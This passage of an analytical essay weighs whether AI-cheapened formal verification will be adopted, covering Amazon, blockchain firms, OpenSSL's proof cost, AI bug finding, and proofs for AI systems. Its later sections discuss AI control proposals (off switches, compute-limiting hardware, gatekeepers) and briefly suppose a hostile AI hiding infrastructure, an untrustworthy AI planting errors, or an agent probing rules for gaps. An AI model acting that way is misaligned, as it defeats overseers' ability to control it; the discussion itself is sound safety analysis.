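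The team worked out a specification from the old engine's code and documentation. It then wrote a faster engine in Dafny, proved that it always gives the answer the specification requires, and translated it into Java. Average response times fell by 65%. Some of the speedup probably came from the rewrite itself, which Amazon could have done without proofs. But the proofs let the team add optimisations without worrying that one would change who had access to what.

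Amazon wanted verification partly to prevent bugs and partly to change a critical program quickly. Kleppmann compares the cost of bugs with the cost of proofs, but leaves out the benefit of faster changes. That benefit matters for voluntary adoption because the developer keeps most of it, whereas much of the benefit of fewer bugs goes to users.

For a while, though, the proofs slowed down the changes they were supposed to speed up. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team dealt with this largely by hiding irrelevant definitions from Dafny's solver and spelling out more of each argument. Across the project, the number of proof steps that the team's checks flagged as unstable fell from 41 to 4. This approach made the proofs longer, and those for the engine's text-handling code grew from 300 lines to 1,100. AI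 could now write most of those extra lines.

Even if the proofs had taken no effort, Amazon would have saved less than a third of the work on its project. Chakarov and colleagues divide that work into three equal parts. One went into the specification, the proofs and the new code, one into a compiler that produces Java the company's engineers can read, and one into testing.

The team tested mainly to check that the specification matched the old engine's behaviour. It ran the new engine alongside the old one on live traffic until the two had agreed on 10¹⁵ requests in a row, or about 12 days' worth at a billion a second. These tests revealed seven mismatches, all caused by the specification. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to keep the proofs simple, and this occasionally changed a decision.

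Unlike most companies, Amazon has a program that every request passes through and employs the creator of Dafny. Cheaper proofs could justify verifying less critical programs, but only if testing and integration also get cheaper.

### Blockchain firms and the cost of a bug

Blockchain programs often hold their users' money, and an attacker who finds a flaw can take it within minutes. A firm that loses its customers' deposits may well lose its business too, so it bears more of the harm from its own bugs than most software companies do.

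These firms buy proofs, as one would expect from the argument about externalities. Certora, which sells a verification tool for such programs, lists the large financial protocols Aave, Lido and Maker among its users. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains that the company started formal work on Monad's reserve rule before anyone had implemented it, and found the first flaw in the design within a few weeks.

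Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, an essay from another company that sells verification, puts the industry's losses in 2025 at around $3.5 billion. Flaws in code caused perhaps 15–20% of that, or roughly $500–700 million, and most of the rest came from stolen keys and attackers deceiving people. Nethermind thinks the industry spends well under $100 million a year on formal verification, and concludes that the comparison favours verification.

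Whether more verification is worth buying depends on how much loss an extra dollar would prevent, which total losses and total spending don't show. Suppose the industry spent $100 million on verification, and tripling this would prevent a fifth of the losses from code, or $100–140 million. The extra $200 million would not be worth spending. If AI cut the price of the same work by three-quarters, the extra verification would cost $50 million, at most half of the losses it would prevent. Verifying only part of a system can also leave gaps that lead to large losses. Attackers took about $128 million from Balancer, a trading protocol, in November 2025, although parts of it had undergone formal verification.

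Nethermind's claims about the limits of demand are more persuasive, since they go against its commercial interest. It says proof isn't worth the cost for most software, and that audits and continuous testing remain the right baseline for most application code. It sees the strongest case for proving small components that have clear boundaries and that many other programs rely on.

Even customers who care a lot about security often can't use a full proof. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that AI is making formal methods more common in audits, but that an audit of a few weeks rarely has room for a proof that reaches the deployed code. The client's code is usually still changing, and often nobody has written a full specification. The firm instead uses tools such as Lean to look for cases where an expected property fails, and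 its auditors check whether each case is a real bug. This improves the search for bugs but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

### Who paid for the proofs of 2026

The best-known software proofs of 2026 are better evidence about the supply of proofs than about developers' demand for them. Anthropic and Theorem verified code from 123 libraries, and Google DeepMind verified the core of Signal's encryption, apparently at their own expense. These companies sell AI or verification, so they had reasons to pay that ordinary developers don't have.

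Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library, is closer to a project by ordinary users of the technology. Language models wrote all its code, proofs and specifications, and people reviewed the specifications. Its developers have long maintained widely used cryptographic libraries. It covers every algorithm used by one of those libraries, pyca/cryptography for Python, on six families of processor. The proofs show that the code computes the right result and runs in *constant time*, meaning that its timing doesn't reveal secret data such as keys.

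The developers wanted speed as well as security. Code written directly in a processor's instructions can be very fast but is hard for people to review. With a proof checker, the developers can let a model try any optimisation and keep those it can prove correct. Amazon's team benefited from its proofs in much the same way.

The developers announced the library on 28 November 2026 and describe it as an experiment. There is no sign yet that a customer paid for it or that any company relies on it in production. If the experiment succeeds, however, it could spread quickly. If the developers built it into the libraries they already maintain, a great many programs would receive verified code in an ordinary update, without their programmers having to choose verification.

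Theorem has paying customers. VentureBeat describes one that had a 1,500-page specification and an old parser that leaked memory and crashed. The customer urgently needed the parser to run 100 times faster. Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of new code. The customer deployed the code without reading it, relying on an executable specification of a few hundred lines and a check that the code matched the specification.

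This was a commercial choice about production software, and it fits Kleppmann's prediction that proofs would replace review of AI-written code. But the story comes from Theorem, and it doesn't make clear whether the check covered every possible input or only ran many tests.

Theorem also offers free verification to qualifying open-source projects. Its investors, who provided $6 million in its first funding round, are in effect subsidising this, presumably in the hope of finding paying customers later. Maintainers pay nothing and contribute only their time, so the offer is a useful test of whether price was the obstacle. The number of projects that sign up would be a poor measure of adoption, because accepting a free proof commits a maintainer to almost nothing. Better measures would be how many projects merge the bug fixes that a proof requires, and how many still have a valid proof a year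 later.

Some developers now use formal methods to find bugs, without wanting a lasting proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. This use needs no agreed specification or upkeep, so it may spread much faster than maintained proofs. But it doesn't establish that the code is correct, so counting it as verification would overstate adoption.

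### Evidence about ordinary companies

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks it is now hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. He cites the growing number of start-ups, the large projects by AI companies, and the interest of well-known people in the software industry. This evidence shows that people want to sell verification and talk about it, but not that a typical company making payroll software or a hotel booking site has started to use it. No published survey seems to have measured this.

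Usage figures for individual tools are not encouraging. Lemmafit is a free tool that lets Claude Code write the rules of a web application in Dafny, prove them, and translate them into TypeScript, a popular language for websites. Socket's *lemmafit* page records 18 downloads a week. One young tool can't represent the whole market, and some developers may be asking agents to use Lean or Dafny directly. But lemmafit is aimed at the kind of developer who would have to adopt verification for it to become common.

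Midspiral, which makes another TypeScript verification tool, asks for charitable funding in *Making sure that the code AI pushes to the Internet is safe*. It has tried the tool in more than 20 case studies. The appeal suggests that customers don't yet pay enough to support the work, although start-ups often need outside money before they have many customers.

Keles also describes a problem that could limit demand. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. When such proofs took years, people could assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a worthwhile specification, because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Now anyone can prove something trivial in an afternoon. If buyers can't tell such a proof from one with a worthwhile specification, they have little reason to pay extra for the better one.

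### OpenSSL at $14 a package

Companies could also get verified software without buying it if someone verified the free libraries they use. Theorem estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost $220,000, or about $14 for each package that depends on it. Almost any company could afford $14, but as with other shared libraries, no single user has a reason to pay the full $220,000.

Suppose verification is worth $14 to each package. The price would have to halve almost 14 times before any one package's developers would pay for it alone. That would take a little over two years if the price halved every two months, as press reports about Theorem suggest, and 14 years if it halved annually. But if one large user would save $100,000, the price would have to fall by only slightly more than half before that user would pay. How soon someone buys the first proof may therefore depend much more on the largest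 user than on the average one.

Large users do sometimes pay for this sort of work. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* reports that Galois' engineers spent about nine person-months verifying two algorithms in Amazon's cryptographic library. At $250,000 per person-year, that would cost nearly $190,000, a little less than Theorem's estimate for all of OpenSSL, though Galois proved stronger properties. But the proofs cover Amazon's own library, so they don't protect a company that stays with OpenSSL.

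Smaller users could pool their money. An organiser could collect pledges and charge people only if the total reached $220,000, so that nobody paid for an unfinished proof. Companies might still hold back in the hope that others would pledge enough. If the developers of one package in ten took part, each package's share would be about $140, which is small for a business but perhaps not for a volunteer. Contributors would also have to keep paying to repair the proofs as OpenSSL changed.

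Verifying OpenSSL itself has an advantage over writing a verified replacement, whoever pays for the work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the risk that nobody adopts verified code as one of the three main reasons verification is rare. A replacement requires every developer to decide to switch and then test that nothing breaks. If somebody verifies the existing library, its users get the corrected code with their next update.

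### Cheaper attacks and cheaper bug finding

AI both raises and lowers the demand for proofs. It helps attackers find flaws, which makes unverified software riskier to own. Jason Gross, a co-founder of Theorem, told VentureBeat that hacking is getting cheaper so quickly that only verification can provide a defence that lasts more than a few generations of models. But developers can use the same models to find and fix bugs, which costs far less than a proof.

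*OpenAnt* (2026) describes one such system. A language model reads the source code and suggests possible vulnerabilities, which the system then tests by simulating an attacker and generating attacks. It keeps the cost down by skipping code it judges unreachable. Scanning OpenSSL cost $442.66, so for the price of Theorem's proof a company could scan it every day for 16 months.

A scan can miss bugs, so a developer who can scan cheaply will compare the price of a proof with the losses that scanning wouldn't prevent. Suppose bugs would cost the developer $500,000, AI bug finding would prevent 90% of this, and AI-equipped attackers would make the losses five times larger. The table shows how much a proof would be worth if it prevented all the remaining losses.

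| | Without AI bug finding | With AI bug finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks as before | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Attacks with AI | $2.5 million | $250,000 |

At $220,000, the developer would buy the proof in every case except the one where bug finding improves and attacks don't. If both improve, the decision is close. If bug finding prevented 95% of the losses instead of 90%, the proof would be worth only $125,000 and the developer would decline. At $22,000, the developer would buy in all of these cases. Better bug finding therefore means the price has to fall further before the developer buys, but it doesn't eliminate the demand for proofs.

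Finding bugs prevents harm only if someone fixes them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software (Anthropic 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629, or about 12%. The share of real bugs eventually patched should be higher, since some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms. But Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, on its programme for securing critical software, identifies the human capacity to assess bugs and release fixes as the bottleneck.

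Slow patching strengthens the case for proof less than it might seem to. Before anyone can prove that a library never crashes, somebody has to fix every bug that makes it crash, and the same busy maintainers have to accept the fixes. The proof saves them work later because it shows that no bugs of that kind remain, whereas after a scan, a better model may find enough to generate another hundred reports.

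So far, companies seem to have taken up AI bug finding much more readily than formal verification. Anthropic launched a bug-finding programme in April 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that within a couple of months, companies including Cloudflare and Mozilla had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in their own code. The bank JPMorganChase was also a partner. Anthropic had given the partners early access to a powerful model, so this wasn't an ordinary market, but none of them needed to write a formal specification to benefit.

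Donaldson saw a similar contrast before AI, when he moved from formal methods to fuzzing. Fuzzing worked on programs with millions of lines and found bugs that developers quickly fixed, and Google bought the testing company he founded. Keles suggests the difference arises because a person can check a bug report, but has to understand the specification and the formal model to judge a proof. A manager deciding what to pay for may find it easier to value 16 fixed bugs than a theorem.

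### What free certificates did for encrypted websites

The spread of encrypted websites is a useful precedent because the certificates they need went from costing money to being free. A certificate lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the right site. Most owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. In December 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them to the public automatically and for free. As with verification, many of the benefits went to people other than the owner, in this case the site's visitors.

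Mozilla's data from the Firefox browser show how the share of page loads that were encrypted changed.

| End of year | Encrypted page loads | Main change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 40% | Free certificates arrive in December |
| 2016 | about 46% | First full year of free certificates |
| 2017 | about 67% | Chrome starts warning about some unencrypted pages |
| 2018 | about 77% | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages "Not secure" |

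In the first year of free certificates, the share rose by about 6 percentage points. It rose by 21 points the next year, when Google's Chrome browser began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Website owners who had ignored the benefit to visitors now risked losing those visitors. This suggests that the warnings caused much of the increase.

The figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. Web hosting companies needed time to build free certificates into their services, so some of the growth in 2017 was probably a delayed effect of the lower price. The lower price also made the warnings easier to introduce, since browser makers would have faced much more resistance if every small website had needed to buy a certificate to avoid the warnings. Encryption was also already spreading before 2015, and Google had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher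 in search results since 2014.

Let's Encrypt made certificates free and also removed most of the work of getting and installing them. StartCom had given away basic certificates for years, but site owners had to apply for them and install them themselves. A free proof that leaves the developer to write the specification and handle the upkeep is more like StartCom's offer, while Syme's plan for agents that verify code in the background is closer to Let's Encrypt's.

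The comparison with website certificates works best for properties that every program should have. Every basic certificate confirms that a website's owner controls its address, so software can issue one without knowing what the site is for. A proof that a program never crashes is similar, but proving that payroll software pays people correctly requires knowing what the software is supposed to do.

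No law required the browser warnings. A few companies controlled the browsers most people used, and they used that position to put pressure on the owners of insecure websites. App stores, large buyers and package registries could similarly run a proof checker and flag software that has no proof of memory safety.

Let's Encrypt also shows how companies can pay for a shared good without waiting for governments. Its early sponsors included Mozilla, Cisco and the content delivery company Akamai, all of which had an interest in a safer web. Twenty-two sponsors paying $10,000 each would cover Theorem's cost estimate for OpenSSL.

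## Whether cheap software proofs reach AI systems themselves

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to require proofs from AI systems, but the evidence that proofs have become cheap comes from ordinary software, such as compression libraries and messaging apps. An AI system is only partly ordinary software. Programmers write the code that runs a language model, but most of the model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well.

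A law that required proof for AI could cover the software around a model, the model's neural network, or the whole system's effects on the world. Each needs a different kind of proof, and AI has not made all of these kinds cheaper.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

The most ambitious goal is a guarantee about effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their framework, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, has three parts:

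- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the specification is that the car must never hit a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the brakes slow the car by between 5 and 8 metres per second every second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so this one needs between 25 and 40 metres. If the system always starts braking at least 45 metres from an obstacle, a verifier can prove that the car stops in time, and nobody has to know exactly how good the brakes are. On ice, though, the car might slow by only 2 metres per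 second every second and need 100 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply there, because the world model doesn't include braking that weak.

A safety guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a verifier proves the system safe in the model for *n* steps, the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 90% over 10,000 steps, the model's error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. Cheaper proofs would not improve these guarantees, because they depend on the accuracy of the world model.

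### The software that serves a model

Serving code, access rules and the barriers between customers are ordinary software, so the fall in the price of proofs applies to them directly. Keystone, the project in which Donaldson and colleagues are verifying the software that serves language models, has an unusually clean specification to work from. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the tokens so far. A program that simply followed the definition would be far too slow to sell, so real serving software uses several shortcuts:

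- *Continuous batching* processes many customers' requests together and lets new ones join as others finish.
- *Prefix caching* saves intermediate results for text that many requests begin with, so the chip doesn't have to compute them again.
- *Paged attention* stores each request's intermediate results in small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory.

If the software confused two of those blocks, one customer's answer might draw on another customer's confidential document. Keystone aims to prove that the fast program *refines* the mathematical function, which means it produces only results the function allows.

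Such a theorem would also largely isolate customers from one another. The function takes only the weights and the customer's own text, so if the program always matches it, nobody else's text can influence the answer. But the theorem wouldn't cover timing. A request that can use saved results finishes sooner, so an attacker might time their own requests to learn what other customers have sent. Ruling out attacks that overload the service would also require a separate specification, with limits on time and memory.

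Even "the same function" must be defined carefully, because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on an ordinary computer gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order of addition, and batching can change that order. That difference could occasionally change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, so whoever writes the specification has to decide how much rounding error to allow.

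Keystone's theorem would not make a dangerous model safe. If a model's weights produce instructions for building a weapon, verified software would output those instructions unaltered.

Cheap proofs weaken the case for requiring companies to prove that their systems keep each customer's data separate. A company that leaks its business customers' documents will lose some of those customers, so it has a reason to get the proof voluntarily. It can also spread the cost of one proof over every request it serves.

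The opposite is true of software that protects outsiders. Proposals for controlling AI include chips that provably work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time, or obey a remote off switch. A developer gains little from installing an off switch for the public's benefit, however cheap the proof. But what an off switch should do is reasonably clear, so cheaper proofs make it more practical to require one.

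Omohundro now mainly emphasizes controls of this kind. In comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post by Andrew Dickson (2024), he wrote that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and that verified hardware could strictly limit how much computing an AI system can use. Another commenter replied that this would be a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location.

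### The neural network itself

A stricter law might require proofs about the network. Researchers compare tools for producing such proofs at an annual competition, where the most common task is to prove *local robustness*. The verifier takes an image that the network classifies correctly, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that no combination of these changes alters the classification.

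A network with two artificial neurons shows how these tools work. Each neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1:

*a* = max(0, *x*)
*b* = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose the goal is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, which only proves that *y* is at most 2. This bound is too high because *a* and *b* can't both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* is again at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

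In a larger network, every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need a split like this, and 30 such neurons give more than a billion combinations. Good tools avoid most of these splits by calculating tighter estimates, but probably no tool can avoid them in every case. One set of competition tasks turns examples of 3-SAT, a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle, into networks only slightly larger than the puzzles. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

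Verifying a neural network mainly takes computing power. A person supplies the network and the property to check, and the verifier does the rest, so there isn't much human proof-writing for AI to replace. AI can still reduce the labour of building verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), two people spent two months having Claude write *vibecheck*, which came second of 13 tools. It scored 2,279 points in the main track, against 2,344 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on a long series of research papers. *Vibecheck*'s developers think one of its methods for splitting problems may be new, so AI may also help by finding better algorithms.

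α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. But designers simplified some of the networks because full versions would be too hard to verify. Two of these are vision transformers, relatives of the networks in language models. They have only around 70,000 weights each and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, still far fewer than a large language model, and some of its tasks let only a single pixel change.

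One contributor measured how much computing time such proofs take. He trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for four of them were:

| Images and network | Largest change to a pixel | Classified correctly | Proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
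| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across all six networks, and those failures alone used almost 35 days of machine time. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, widening the CIFAR-10 network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the share of images on which the verifier gave no answer. For changes of up to 8/255, widening it left that share almost the same. Training a network to withstand larger changes reduced its accuracy from 84% to 57%. A developer who wants to prove that a network withstands such changes may therefore have to sell a less accurate one, even if proofs become cheaper.

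Users also can't always rely on a small, trusted checker, as they can with Lean, because most of these verifiers report a verdict without a proof that other software could check. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs is a longer-term goal of the competition.

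ARIA hopes to avoid much of the search by training *neural certificates*. For example, a network can learn to assign a number to every state of a machine. If the number always falls as the machine runs, the machine must settle into a stable state. Training finds a candidate network, and a verifier then only has to confirm that the number always falls. One set of competition tasks does this for a drone's controller. The tasks approximate the drone's movement with another small network, so the proof applies only to that approximation.

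Properties of networks that handle language are also hard to state. The competition task closest to a chatbot concerns a small network that recognises when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each question many times and drew a box around the resulting points, and verifiers had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers a network with 128 hidden neurons but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of could fall outside the box.

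Cheap software proofs barely change the case for mandating proofs about large networks. No developer could comply at any price with a law that required proofs about the network inside a frontier language model. Such a law would in effect be a ban, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

Proofs are more practical for small networks that control machines. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, 45 networks with 300 neurons each advise which way to turn, and researchers have written ten formal properties for them. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now gives each tool under two minutes per property. A regulator could reasonably require proofs for networks of this size, but the main reasons are better verifiers and faster chips.

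### Harm in the world

Proving that a system won't cause harm requires a model of whatever it might harm. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

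Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous pathogens. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to simulate a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a valid proof, a buyer couldn't easily confirm that it described the machine they had bought. A user would have the same problem with a chatbot accessed over the internet.

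Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety doesn't need this much precision. The world model can be vague as long as the range it allows always includes what actually happens, as with the brakes in the car example. To prove that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. This wouldn't require simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

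That answers the objection about simulating bodies, but partly by changing the specification from "harmless" to "cannot enter human cells". The new specification would miss one of Dickson's own examples, DNA that gene editing inserts directly into a cell. The protein model must also never overlook a dangerous pair, and only experiments can provide evidence that it doesn't. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is much more pessimistic about the biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

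Ammann also wants systems to compare the world with the model as they run. If the two diverge, a simpler and more cautious backup takes over. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still recover from wherever the AI system might be a step or two from now. In the car, sensors might detect that the brakes were weaker than the model assumed, and the backup could slow the car well before the next obstacle. This design is sensible for machines that have a safe fallback, but it helps much less against a single irreversible action, such as releasing a pathogen or telling somebody how to make one.

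As for matching a proof to a machine, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which in turn depends on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Omohundro compares the task to building bridges. Engineers follow design rules they have good reason to trust instead of simulating every atom in a bridge, and Lean could certify that an AI-designed bridge follows the same rules. The history of bridges partly supports the comparison. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But nobody has comparable rules for an AI agent that can act anywhere on the internet. Engineers also had many failed bridges to learn from, and an AI agent, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in the rules.

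One of Dickson's readers showed how hard such rules would be to write, even with no biology involved. Suppose a program sends a series of normal requests to somebody else's database server and triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program could never do this, its developer would need a formal description of every server it might contact, including the unknown bugs. Proving that a program never harms anything else is therefore harder than proving that it resists attack, which requires specifying only what the program itself may do.

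### Whether AI could build the world models

The framework's defenders expect AI to do much of the modelling as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read and check. Ammann would have AI propose parts of a model and look for surprising consequences but would keep experts in charge, because an untrustworthy AI could introduce errors on purpose. Omohundro hopes that autoformalization will turn textbooks, manuals and design documents into formal rules.

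Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proofs, but saw little sign that it would transform modelling and specification. AI has since become much better at proofs, but there is still little evidence on modelling. In the SysMoBench tests, AI-written models of large systems often didn't match the real code, though the researchers could check the models by running the software. Scientists can also test a world model's everyday predictions, but its most important predictions are about how disasters happen, and nobody can stage disasters repeatedly to test those.

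Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't read or trust. Their stronger point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A formal world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them.

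The two sides disagree less about chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues say it would be very hard to specify what makes advice harmful, because harm depends on so many facts about the world and people dispute what counts as harm. Ammann thinks natural language is too open-ended for the framework to be a promising way to build safe chatbots. She thinks it is more promising for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well.

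In those narrower settings, cheap proofs somewhat strengthen the case for a mandate. A grid operator already has tested models of the grid, most of the harm from a blackout falls on other people, and a cheaper proof makes a rule less burdensome. For general-purpose AI, cheap proofs don't change the case, because there is no agreed specification to prove and no validated world model to prove it in. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks such tools couldn't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI. If he is right, companies won't voluntarily replace their more capable systems with such tools, even if proofs cost nothing.

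### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA originally wanted its Safeguarded AI programme to apply to AI systems themselves. The plan it published in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, software that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

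In November 2025 the agency cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that the agency would have rejected all the applicants. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside to open-source tools for modelling and verification. This is good evidence for the optimists about price, since a public funder decided it no longer needed to pay for better provers.

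Ammann has since taken over, and the plan ARIA published under her name in May 2026 adds a political reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

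ARIA still pays for research into describing physical systems mathematically, and wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. It doesn't say that world models have failed. Dalrymple said that AI was changing society sooner than he had expected, which made it important to have an effect quickly, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Specifications are also easiest to write and test for software, and ARIA expects trust to depend mostly on those specifications and their assumptions as proofs get cheaper.

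A gatekeeper that every powerful AI system had to pass through would effectively have been a mandate. The agency lost confidence that agreement on a gatekeeper would come in time during the same period in which AI learned to write the proofs. It still hopes that working examples will change what regulators believe is achievable. A verified firewall could do that for network software, but it would provide much less evidence about whether anyone can specify safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI.
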